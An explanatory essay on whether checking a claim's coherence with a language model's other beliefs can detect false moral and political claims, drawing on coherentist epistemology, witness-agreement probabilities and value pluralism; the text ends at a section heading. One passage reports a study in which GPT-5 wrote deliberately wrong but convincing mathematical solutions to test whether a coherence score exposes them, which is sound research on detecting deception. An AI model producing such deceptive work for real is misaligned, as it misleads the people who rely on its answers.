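# Can coherence with a model's other beliefs detect false moral and political claims?

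## What it means to test a claim against a model's other beliefs

A language model will answer almost any question, including many for which nobody has an answer key. Several methods try to detect false answers without a key by checking whether a claim fits the other things the same model says or represents. They rest on an old philosophical idea that true claims are consistent with one another, while false ones tend not to be. Researchers developed these methods mostly on factual questions, where the idea is plausible. It is harder to tell whether it also holds for claims about what is right, just or better.

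### The web of truth

In an April 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, explained why a model might become more accurate than the text it learned from. He described "some relatively simple web of truth out there in the world", in which all the true things connect, "whereas lies are kind of disconnected". *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) starts from this remark. It calls truth in a domain systematic when the truths there are consistent and support one another, so that one can infer missing ones from the rest.

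Amodei's example was arithmetic. According to a transcript reposted online as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could add 20-digit numbers with about 99.9 percent accuracy, although the internet is full of wrong sums. Amodei attributed this to simplicity, because a single procedure yields all the correct sums and a model can learn that procedure more easily than it can learn to be right nine times in ten. Amodei also mentioned "inaccurate political views" as another kind of error found online. Moving from arithmetic to politics is a large step, because nobody has a comparable procedure for reaching correct political views.

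A geography example shows how a model's other beliefs are supposed to expose a false one. Suppose a model states that Prague is west of Paris. It also states that Paris is in France, that Prague is in the Czech Republic, that Germany lies between the two countries, and that a train going east from Paris reaches Germany. Together, these other claims imply that Prague is east of Paris, so the model's claims can't all be true. Placing Germany west of France would preserve the false claim, but the model would then also have to change its beliefs about where the Rhine and Poland are. Rejecting the claim about Prague requires far fewer changes, so we can identify the error without consulting an atlas.

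The same connections can be used to recover a missing claim. Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, a three-by-three grid with one x in it. If the x is not in the top row, the bottom row, or the right-hand square of the middle row, it cannot be in the right-hand column. We can infer that last statement from the others even if someone has deleted it from a list of statements about the grid.

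Suppose we test a moral claim instead of the one about Prague, namely that it is wrong to lie to a friend to spare her feelings. The model also says that friends owe one another honesty, that friends owe one another kindness, and that it is fine to praise a present one dislikes. The statement about honesty supports the claim. The statement about kindness counts against it without contradicting it, since a person can accept both duties and think that honesty matters more here. The statement about the present comes closest to contradicting it, though a defender could reply that a present matters less than other things friends lie about. Even if the contradiction is real, the model's other statements don't settle which of the two to give up, and we can't look up the answer as we could look up Prague in an atlas. Queloz argues that some conflicts of this kind lie in the values themselves. If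 so, finding one need not be a sign of error.

### Consistency, coherence and the two kinds of claim

A descriptive claim is about how things are, such as "Paris is west of Prague." A normative claim is about what is good, right or just, or what somebody ought to do. Moral and political claims are normative, but many political statements also contain descriptive claims. For example, "The state should raise the minimum wage, because that would reduce poverty" combines a recommendation with a prediction. Economists can study the prediction, but their findings cannot settle whether the state should raise the minimum wage. A method that flags the statement as false may have detected only an error in the prediction.

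Consistency is the absence of contradiction among a set of claims. A contradiction can be direct, when somebody asserts both a claim and its negation, or indirect, when the claims lead to incompatible conclusions, as in the case of Prague. Consistency is a weak requirement, since "Proust was French" and "penguins cannot fly" are consistent even though neither is a reason to accept the other. Coherence is consistency plus mutual support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* says philosophers usually take it to include logical consistency, relations of explanation, and various inductive relations.

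A coherence theory of truth holds that a claim is true because it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. A coherence theory of justification holds only that belonging to such a system gives a person reason to believe the claim, which may still be false. Modern coherence theorists typically accept the second theory but not the first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. A method for detecting false claims needs only something like the second theory, in which coherence is evidence of truth.

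Machine-learning researchers use "consistency" and "coherence" more loosely. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency, with some definitions contradicting others. They also point out that a model can be internally consistent and factually wrong. Some papers use "coherence" for joint predictability, meaning how probable a whole set of answers is according to a model. Answers can be jointly predictable without supporting one another. Anyone who knows a voter's position on gun control can often guess that voter's position on taxes, but the first is hardly a reason for the second.

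### From text to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Queloz reports that after "the best type of pet is a", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 assigned a probability of 59.49 percent to "dog", 18.74 percent to "cat" and 0.72 percent to "horse". A researcher can find out how a model treats a claim by asking it whether the claim is true and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false".

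To get from the text to the probabilities, the model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that change them. These intermediate vectors are called activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small, separate classifier that takes only activations as input, not the sentence itself, and is used to predict some property, such as whether the sentence was true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether somebody believes a claim.

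The choice of model to examine also matters. In the first phase of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a passage, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text reads like an editorial, the likely continuation is more of the same editorial, whatever cause it supports. Further training turns the base model into an assistant. The model learns to imitate good example conversations, then people rate its answers and training makes the kind they rated highly more likely. An assistant's answer to a moral question therefore depends partly on what its raters and developers approved of, while a base model's answer depends more on who seems to be writing.

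### What counts as a belief of a model

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and so about whether a model could have one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main theories. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave, and perhaps to think and feel, in suitable ways. Interpretationists attribute a belief when doing so makes good sense of behaviour, and representationalists place stronger requirements on a system's internal states. On almost all the theories the paper considers, systems built on language models can have beliefs.

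Testing claims against one another requires only a loose sense of belief, in which a model believes something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well attributed beliefs predict models' answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number from the answers to some prompts, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the answers to the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of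 the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models.

So the word "belief" is justified for strong models, at least in these domains. This may not hold for moral claims. Every question in the study has a factual answer (the patient has the disease or does not), and none is moral, so we don't know whether one number would describe a model's answers about euthanasia as well. Also, most experiments on moral claims used small open models that trail the frontier of late 2026 and are closer to the models that the description fit badly.

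Beliefs in this sense can also shift with context. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before stating a probability, and about half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences in the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, show that a prompt can sometimes appear to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts something it said elsewhere may be honest both times. A contradiction between two conversations is therefore weaker evidence of a false claim than a contradiction within one.

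Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a model's internal representation should meet, to a reasonable degree, to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each standard raises a different problem when the claims are moral.

Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right about claims that have settled answers and that the model should have learned. Contested claims, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's examples "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", can't be used for this check because they lack settled answers. The same is true of the moral and political claims that people most want to test. A probe can also score well without tracking truth. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on labelled true and false statements, with impressive results. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is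 not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had picked up something that matched truth only on the original kind of sentence.

A coherence test can be used without knowing which claims are true. No one knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that gives high probability to both "even" and "odd" has made a mistake. However, properties other than truth can also pass such a test. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of being "believed by most Westerners". If most Westerners believe a claim, then most of them do not believe its negation, so a probe that tracked popularity would give opposite answers to the two, just as a probe for truth would. Testing combined claims as well could help somewhat, because majority opinion can be logically inconsistent in a way that truth cannot.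 For example, sixty percent of people may accept one claim and sixty percent another, while only twenty percent accept both. Even so, Herrmann and Levinstein expect many properties other than belief to approximately pass wider tests.

Most of the hope for moral claims depends on the standard of uniformity, which requires a model to represent truth in the same way across domains. A probe that works for cities and plants would then also work in domains where nobody has labels. The evidence so far is discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false could differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that such directions are reliable mainly when the model has to recall a fact, and break down when it must first work out intermediate results. Judging a hard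 moral case seems closer to working something out than to recalling a fact, though neither result comes from moral claims.

Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations so that a claim marked as true is marked as false, then checking whether the answers get worse as expected.

### The methods, and what they might detect

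Five ways of comparing a model's answers or internal states with one another come up in research on this problem:

- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels by requiring opposite answers to a statement and its negation.
- Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for the set of labels that a model finds most mutually predictable and free of contradiction.
- Self-consistency decoding samples many answers to one question and keeps the most common.
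- Tests with matched cases put the same moral question twice, changing only a detail that should not matter, and look for answers that conflict.
- Debate has two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who decides which is right.

When one of these methods marks a claim as bad, it may have detected that the claim is false, that the model does not believe it, or that most people reject it. For ordinary facts, the distinction rarely matters. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, a decent model represents it as true, and nearly everybody accepts it. But a moral claim can be false even though the model believes it and most people accept it. Suppose a model's training text came entirely from a slaveholding society where most writers defended slavery. The model would probably believe the false claim that slavery is permissible, and most people around it would agree, so a detector of disbelief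 or unpopularity would not flag the claim. An assistant might also make a moral statement it does not believe, only because raters liked such statements. A detector of disbelief would flag that statement even if it were true.

Moral benchmarks measure only the third of these properties, rejection by people, and usually by only a few people. Researchers call the labels used to score a method "ground truth", but on a moral benchmark these labels are usually human judgments. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) are unusually open about how they got their labels in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. Five annotators rated 242 pairs of short phrases, with one phrase in each pair meant to be better than the other (comforting a crying child versus mocking one, for example). The final set contains the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators picked the intended phrase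 as better and at least four identified the intended kind of standard, moral or otherwise.

Keeping only items on which annotators agree is a sensible rule for finding the parts of a model that respond to moral content. But a score of 90 percent on those items would measure agreement with annotators on questions chosen because annotators agree. For the crying child, such agreement is probably good evidence of what is actually better. It would be much weaker evidence on abortion or inheritance tax, where a check that needs no answer key would be most useful but this kind of filter would remove the item.

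A high benchmark score therefore does not establish that a method tracks what the model itself holds, or that it tracks moral falsehood. To show the first, a researcher would need something like the intervention described under "use", which alters the representation and checks whether the model's moral answers change with it. Showing the second would require an argument that moral claims that fit together tend to be true, which no benchmark of this kind can provide.

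## When agreement among beliefs is evidence of truth

A novel can be coherent even though none of it happened. Its characters' motives explain what they do, and its events don't contradict one another. Another novelist could write an equally coherent story about the same people that contradicts the first. Critics of coherence theories have raised both points, which Erik Olsson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence, discusses as the isolation objection and the alternative systems objection. In the first, critics ask why coherence should be evidence about the world if it depends only on how claims relate to one another. In the second, they ask how it could help us choose between incompatible systems that are equally coherent.

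Most coherentists reply that they do not start from arbitrary claims. C. I. Lewis started from facts that somebody asserts, Nicholas Rescher from claims that have something in their favour, and Laurence BonJour from beliefs that come to us spontaneously, as when we look out of a window. A novel contains nothing of the kind, because one author invented all of it. Its parts agree because the author planned them that way. On this view, coherence is evidence only for claims from a suitable source, so anyone who relies on coherence has to say something about where the claims came from.

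### Three witnesses

In 1946, Lewis gave the example of a group of rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose three people saw a car leave, and beforehand we think it equally likely that John was driving and that he was not. Each witness gets such questions right 70 percent of the time, and all three say it was John. If John was driving, the probability that all three would say so is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. If he was not, the probability that all three would mistakenly say he was is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. The probability that John was driving is therefore 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93 percent, compared with 70 percent if only one witness had said so.

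Now suppose only one of the three saw the driver, and the other two repeat what that witness said. The reports still agree, but the probability stays at 70 percent.

Agreement raises the probability of truth on two conditions. First, each source must be right more often than chance. Agreement among three independent witnesses leaves the probability at 50 percent if each is right half the time, and lowers it to about 7 percent if each is right only 30 percent of the time. Second, the sources must not share their errors. More exactly, once we know whether John was driving, learning what one witness said should not change what we expect another to say. Philosophers call this conditional independence.

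Suspected copying weakens the evidence from agreement nearly as much as certain copying does. If there is an even chance that all three witnesses are repeating one source, their agreement makes it only 76 percent likely that John was driving. Adding witnesses does not help, and with a hundred in agreement the figure falls back to about 70 percent. A hundred independent people who are each wrong 30 percent of the time would almost never all agree, so their unanimity strongly suggests that they had one source.

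Moral beliefs have several possible sources of shared error. People who grew up in one culture learned many of the same views. Evolution may have influenced everybody. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) examines arguments by Sharon Street and Richard Joyce that our moral beliefs are systematically unjustified if moral truths are independent of our minds. Street and Joyce reason that natural selection favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were true. If so, asking more people would not expose the error. A language model adds another possible source of shared error. Its answers may draw on many writers, but those writers often copied one another, and a single network has blended what they wrote.

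Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010) describes a case with ten suspects, each with a 10 percent initial probability of guilt. Suppose a witness is right 70 percent of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects. If two such witnesses independently name Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 10 to 98 percent, because two mistaken witnesses would seldom name the same innocent person. Moral questions put to a model often allow only two answers, such as "permissible" and "wrong", in which case any two mistaken sources will agree.

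BonJour once argued that agreement among independent sources is evidence of truth even if the sources have no credibility of their own. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved him wrong, at least when his view is put in the usual probabilistic terms. If no report changes the probability of a claim on its own, and the reports are conditionally independent, then all of them together don't change it either. For example, if two witnesses each draw a name from a hat containing the names of ten suspects, they are equally unlikely to both draw Smith whether or not he did it, so their agreement is no evidence that he did.

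Not everyone accepts that this proof settles the dispute. Huemer now thinks it uses the wrong definitions of independence and of lacking credibility. Roche reads BonJour as speaking of reports that leave a claim with a probability of 50 percent. With ten suspects, one such report would raise the probability that Smith is guilty from 10 percent to 50, and a second, independent report would raise it to 90. But on that reading the sources do carry some information. Coherence can strengthen existing support, but it is doubtful that it can create any. For moral claims, then, we would first need a reason to think that the judgments we are comparing are at least somewhat reliable.

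### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Suppose Jane tells us that Tweety is a bird, and Carl tells us that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit badly together. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both could be true, so the three claims are more coherent than the first two alone. But all three cannot be more likely to be true than just the first two. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a similar detective story in 1994 to argue that coherence is not "truth conducive", and Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted their proof while defending coherentism. Luc Bovens and Olsson later pointed out that the argument leaves out the evidence Rick's report adds. We should compare the probability of two claims given two reports with the probability of three claims given three reports, and the larger, more coherent set is sometimes more probable.

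Later results are harder to avoid because they assume conditions that favor coherence in nearly every way. The sources are conditionally independent, each has some credibility, and the comparison holds their reliability fixed. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that, even under these conditions, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent set of claims is at least as likely to be true. They constructed two sets of three claims, one of which is more probable when the sources are poor and the other when the sources are good. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability.

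Olsson's version needs only two witnesses who agree. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true together by the product of their separate probabilities. Two reports that name the same person score 2 if there were two equally likely suspects and 10 if there were ten. Suppose each witness either knows who did it or guesses at random. If the chance of knowing is one in two, the person named is guilty with a probability of 93 percent among ten suspects and 90 percent among two, so the more coherent reports are more likely to be true. If the chance of knowing is one in ten, the probability is 33 percent among ten suspects and 60 percent among two, so the more coherent reports are less likely to be true.

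Olsson (2005), in *Against Coherence*, concludes that people have widely overestimated the value of coherence. But Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that, on almost all the established measures of coherence, a more coherent set of beliefs is more probable in most cases. Olsson also grants that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. Using incoherence this way is most relevant to detecting false claims, and it doesn't require the stronger claim that a coherent set of beliefs is probably true.

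### Coherence as joint predictability

Machine-learning researchers have a theory of their own about why models sometimes improve when they make their answers fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, consider a list of questions and a complete set of answers, one for each question. What they call the coherence of the set is its joint predictability according to a model. For answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, they define it as

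log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here P is the probability the model assigns, and the bar means "given". Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. In theory, the order of the questions doesn't affect the sum, but this is only approximately true for a real language model because it processes its examples in sequence.

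Their illustration concerns sauces. The table shows how probable each pair of habits is, with very small probabilities rounded to zero.

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 for each food, less than mustard for burgers (0.35) or ketchup for fries (0.35). But mayonnaise with both is the most probable pair, at 0.3 against 0.175 for mustard with ketchup, or −1.74 against −2.51 on the logarithmic scale. This is because everyone who uses mayonnaise on one food also uses it on the other. Nothing in the example makes mayonnaise correct, and 70 percent of the probability belongs to people who never use it.

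Joint predictability also measures how briefly one can describe a set of answers. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely messages, and the ideal length for a message with probability P is −log₂ P bits. Mayonnaise with both therefore takes 1.74 bits and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. Maximizing joint predictability means looking for the set of answers with the shortest description, and a set that follows from a few principles tends to have a short one. This matches Amodei's account of addition, where one procedure yields all the correct sums.

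Joint probability, however, is a poor measure of mutual support. Olsson rejects it in his encyclopedia entry using two cases. In the first, two witnesses both say that John did it. In the second, one witness says "John or James" and the other says "John or Mary". In each case, both claims are true exactly when John did it, so the joint probability is the same, although the first two witnesses agree much more fully. Shogenji's measure corrects for this by dividing the joint probability by the product of the claims' separate probabilities.

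### One objective behind several methods

Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million sets of answers, so scoring every set is infeasible for a long list. Qiu and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, a standard shortcut. The algorithm picks a question, discards its current answer, draws a new one from the model given all the other answers, and repeats this many times. A setting called inverse temperature controls how strongly the algorithm weights its draws towards probable answers. At 1, it visits sets of answers in proportion to their probability, and at higher values it concentrates on the most probable sets.

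The exchange of arguments in a debate fits this scheme exactly, with the two questions "Why is the claim correct?" and "Why is it incorrect?" Each side rewrites its argument in response to the other's, just as Gibbs sampling redraws one answer given the rest. But the algorithm has no judge, so the theory does not explain why a judge would decide correctly.

In simple bootstrapping, a model answers questions one after another with its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. Qiu and colleagues prove that this matches their objective at an inverse temperature of 1, which adds no extra preference for the most predictable sets of answers, and approximates it at nearby values. Bootstrapping may be a poor substitute for Gibbs sampling at high inverse temperatures, where Gibbs sampling is most useful. Internal coherence maximization optimizes a variant of the objective that predicts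 each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. The two scores are close when there are already so many answers that a few more barely change a prediction.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theoretical result, Theorem 5.5, is about learning from a limited number of correct labels. A flexible model can fit those labels perfectly and still do badly on new questions. One remedy is to choose the answers that fit the labels best after subtracting a penalty for long descriptions. Measuring length requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over sets of answers, chosen before seeing the labels. The theorem gives a minimum accuracy that this procedure reaches with high probability. The minimum is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generated the data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (how badly one distribution predicts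 samples from another). Qiu and colleagues regard a pretrained language model as the best prior available because it has learned from an enormous sample of text.

Qiu and colleagues caution that a method with the best guaranteed minimum may still do worse than others on ordinary problems, and they have not run the comparison. Their result also concerns the worst outcomes and relies on a strong assumption about how rare those are. The theorem assumes labels, whereas the methods discussed here search for predictable answers without any, on the theory that pretraining has already supplied the supervision. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture, with an informal argument, that maximizing joint predictability alone gives an equivalent result.

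A simpler bound in the same paper gives a sense of scale. If the correct answers take L bits to describe under the prior, and there are N labelled examples, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy is at least

1 − √[(4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N].

The bound guarantees less accuracy when the model assigns lower probabilities to the correct answers, because they then take more bits to encode. Suppose they take 50 bits and we want 95 percent confidence. With 10,000 labels, the guaranteed accuracy is about 85 percent. With 200 labels, the bound guarantees nothing. If the correct answers take 500 bits, even 10,000 labels guarantee only about 55 percent.

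### What the experiments tested

Qiu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. None of them tests questions about values, and all use models less capable than the best of late 2026. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard problems in applied mathematics and, on request, wrong but convincing ones. A far smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then scored them. It gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each one alone. But the honest ones scored higher when it took solutions to related problems in groups of about five and measured how much they raised one another's probability, which is the logarithm of Shogenji's measure. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a deceptive solution fits badly with related work because it has to avoid true statements that would expose it. The result is good evidence that comparing answers can reveal something that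 reading each one alone does not, but it comes from mathematics, where true statements are connected.

Another experiment used a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. With the best setting, 40 rounds of resampling raised its accuracy on the problems in the search from about 25 to 36 percent. In a separate run, accuracy on held-out problems rose from about 30 percent to between 38 and 40 percent. A third experiment compared priors by checking how well joint predictability tracked eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. With larger priors, it tracked the ratings best when the prior was a base model and worst when the prior was a chat model. This is some reason to prefer base models as priors, although people's preferences are a weak stand-in for truth.

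In the experiment closest to ethics, which was about style, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly generated new answers to 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from somebody who had just lost a job. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had drifted into the style of the emotional ones, and the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The answers became more alike because the style of the smaller group spread to the larger one. Qiu and colleagues say that they chose the setup with the clearest effect, and that two others gave less consistent results. The experiment did not test whether a moral outlook could spread in the same way.

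### What the guarantee means for ethics

In this theory, accuracy is the probability that an answer matches one drawn from the distribution that generated the data. For arithmetic, that is close to what we want, as long as the answers in the data are correct. For ethics, whether it is what we want depends on where the answers come from. If they come from human text, a model could be perfectly accurate in this sense by reproducing what people wrote, including their moral mistakes.

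The model trained only on text from a slaveholding society would assign a shorter description to answers that consistently defend slavery than to answers that condemn it. Maximizing joint predictability would therefore favour the defence. More text by the same writers would bring the prior closer to the distribution that produced the text, which would improve the guarantee, but the method would still favour answers that defend slavery.

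Modern training text contains many moral outlooks, and a prior learned from it favours the one that is most predictable as a whole, which may not be the most popular. Suppose 30 percent of writers follow the same party line on every question, while the other 70 percent combine their views freely. The party line can then be the most probable complete set of answers even if most writers reject each part of it.

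Qiu and colleagues argue that most coherent but false belief systems, such as conspiracy theories, contradict the training text, so a pretrained model assigns them low probability from the start. They add that the true set of answers must be more predictable than the average set drawn from the prior, though it need not contain the most likely answer to every question. If this condition fails, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Their argument is reasonable for a conspiracy theory about the moon landing, because a great deal of text records what happened, but less convincing for a moral error that most writers shared, because the training text would reflect that error.

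They too use slavery as an example. They write that people usually discover that an ideology is wrong, as with the moral defence of slavery, when it doesn't cohere with new observations, and they count the idea of universal human rights as one such observation. But that idea is a moral claim, unlike the result of a measurement, and a defender of slavery could restore consistency by denying that rights are universal.

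They suggest that one could instead use a model trained to have good values as the prior. Answers that conflict with those values would then have long descriptions. This could help us apply values we already trust to many questions, but we could not use it to check whether those values are right, since the trainers chose them beforehand.

### The calibration problem

Everything so far depends on whether the sources are better than chance, and we cannot learn that from agreement alone. Three independent witnesses are unanimous in 37 percent of cases whether each is right 70 percent of the time or 30 percent of the time. If true and false claims are equally common, every other pattern of answers also has the same frequency at both levels of accuracy. With factual questions, we can find out which level the witnesses have by looking up a few answers.

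In *Sarah McGrath*, a podcast episode about moral experts, the philosopher Sarah McGrath tells Pierson and Gibert that she doubts ethics has such a straightforward test of reliability. We can check a weather app by going outside to see whether it rains, and we can judge a cobbler by the shoes without being cobblers. But if a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree, we have to use our own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable, and that is not an independent check. People with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it. Formal qualifications help little, since moral philosophers who know all the theories still disagree. Cholbi argues more generally that the conditions for being a moral expert are not independent of moral theory, so a dispute between theories can lead to a dispute about whom to trust.

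This matters more in ethics because moral philosophers rely heavily on coherence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes coherentism as a minority position in the theory of knowledge that is probably widely accepted only in moral epistemology.

McGrath's working hypothesis, according to Phillips's (2020) review of her book *Moral Knowledge*, is that we can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways we acquire ordinary empirical knowledge. She thinks the difference from weather forecasting is one of degree. An unjust society may suffer unrest, for example, which gives us some feedback on its policies. But this feedback is hard to interpret, because just reforms can also cause unrest, and a brutal government may keep an unjust society quiet.

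McGrath's second reply uses track records. If you and I have often disagreed, and after reflection I have usually come to agree with you, I have some reason to think you are right about what we still dispute. One could test a model by checking whether its answers match the judgments people later reach after more thought. The test is informative if reflection tends to improve people's judgments. If opinion only drifts, a good record may show only skill at predicting the drift. McGrath also mentions Jeremy Bentham's early concern for animals and John Stuart Mill's for women, and allows that being ahead on such issues counts in favour of utilitarianism. The same difficulty arises here, because we judge who was ahead by what we now believe.

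Moral deference raises a different puzzle. McGrath argued in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that if there are deep and unobvious moral facts, we should expect some people to be better placed to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than deferring to a geographer. Yet it does seem odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because somebody said so. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, reply that this seems odd because it is like deferring to a peer, somebody no better placed than oneself. Moral questions could then have objective answers but no recognizable experts. That is a good defence of moral truth, but it leaves researchers without anyone whose judgments on hard questions could serve as an answer key.

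Testing a source on easy cases is the most practical way to check whether it does better than chance. Hardly anyone doubts that torturing babies for fun is wrong, and we can be more confident of that than of any theory about how we know it. A source that gets many such cases right probably does better than chance on similar questions. This is enough to distinguish the witnesses who are right 70 percent of the time from those who are right 30 percent. But success on easy cases, like a high benchmark score, is much weaker evidence about contested ones, where the source may make the same errors as everyone else.

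## Whether moral and political truths form a connected system

If moral truths support one another as truths about places do, someone who lost half of a list of correct moral answers could work out much of the missing half from what remained. If they don't, the lost answers could not be recovered this way. Queloz argues that truth in ethics and politics is largely unsystematic, which would make these subjects harder for language models to learn than geography or arithmetic. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the opposite view in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), arguing that all true values support one another.

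### Filling gaps and finding errors

In Rescher's grid, the x is in the left-hand square of the middle row. Rescher lists seven truths about it: there is exactly one x, and it is not in the top row, not in the bottom row, not in the middle column, not in the right-hand column, not on a diagonal, and not in the right-hand square of the middle row. If we delete any one of the six statements about position, the remaining truths still imply it. If we delete two, the remaining truths may no longer imply them. Without the statements about the right-hand column and the right-hand square, for instance, the x could be at either end of the middle row.

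We can also use the list to detect errors. If somebody miscopies one entry as "the x is in the right-hand column", the statements contradict one another. We then know that there is a mistake, but not where it is, because we could remove the contradiction either by correcting that entry or by rejecting the one about the right-hand square. An eighth statement, that the x touches the left-hand edge, would favour correcting the miscopied entry, because keeping it would then mean rejecting two others.

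Queloz suggests that authoritative sources could break ties of this kind. In a connected domain, a few trusted statements can be used to correct many others, even on different subjects, because the implications of the errors conflict with those of the trusted statements. Similarly, if several witnesses have agreed on a false story, it will sooner or later contradict something a detective has established beyond doubt, and all the testimony that depended on the story will become suspect.

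Connections between claims can also spread errors, as the medieval philosopher Walter Burley observed. "Paris is west of Prague" and "Proust was French" are both true, so it is also true that either Paris is west of Prague or Proust was not French. Someone who still believes this either-or statement but comes to deny that Paris is west of Prague must conclude that Proust was not French. A model that reasoned correctly from one falsehood could therefore come to believe many more.

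Using coherence to fill gaps requires truths that support one another, and using it to find errors requires truths that don't conflict. Queloz draws on value pluralism to argue that ethics often lacks both.

### The pluralist argument

Queloz presents value pluralism as a combination of four claims. There are several basic values. Some of them are incompatible, so pursuing one means sacrificing another. Many are incommensurable: there is no common unit for measuring how much kindness a given amount of honesty is worth, and no fixed rule for ranking one above the other. Finally, truths about values need not fit together in a single system.

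Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas most closely associated with pluralism, wrote that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together". He meant this as a conceptual truth. More money or time would not remove the conflict between justice and mercy, because a judge who shows mercy punishes someone less than justice requires.

Incommensurable values can still be comparable. Ruth Chang points out that we can compare two things without a unit for measuring them, and a person can have good reasons to think that honesty matters more than kindness in a particular situation. But these reasons depend on the situation. Knowing that honesty mattered more when a friend asked about a medical diagnosis does little to help us decide what to say when she asks about a novel she wrote.

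The fourth claim comes partly from Thomas Nagel's essay "Pluralism and Coherence" (2001). Nagel held that truths in science, mathematics and history have to be consistent, but that our beliefs about value are not part of "the attempt to describe a single world". David Wiggins and Bernard Williams had given a reason for this in 1978. A physicist looking for the simplest theory assumes that something underlies the observations and that a simple theory might describe it correctly. Moral philosophy deals with a mixed collection of human concerns, and Wiggins and Williams saw no deeper level for a theory to discover. "This is not a subject after all where very much is hidden," they wrote. If they are right, simplicity, which Amodei's explanation of how a model learns addition depends on, is a poor guide to moral truth.

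Queloz concludes from these claims that two conflicting beliefs about value, unlike two conflicting beliefs about geography, may both be true. When beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, and we should be less confident of both until we find out which. But if both beliefs about value are true, discarding one makes our picture of the subject worse. Queloz makes this criticism of a 2024 project by Feng and colleagues, who extracted moral and legal requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency. If the requirements really do conflict, the filtered set misrepresents them.

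A model can instead record the conflicts between values, as Sorensen and colleagues trained one called Kaleido to do in 2024. Given a situation such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates a hundred considerations, removes irrelevant and repeated ones, and estimates whether each of the rest supports or opposes the act. Honesty and the friend's well-being can both stay on the list. Queloz thinks this could remind people of considerations they had overlooked. But Kaleido learned from considerations that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written, and if truths about value are unconnected, it cannot infer the considerations GPT-4 left out.

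### Do conflicting values contradict each other?

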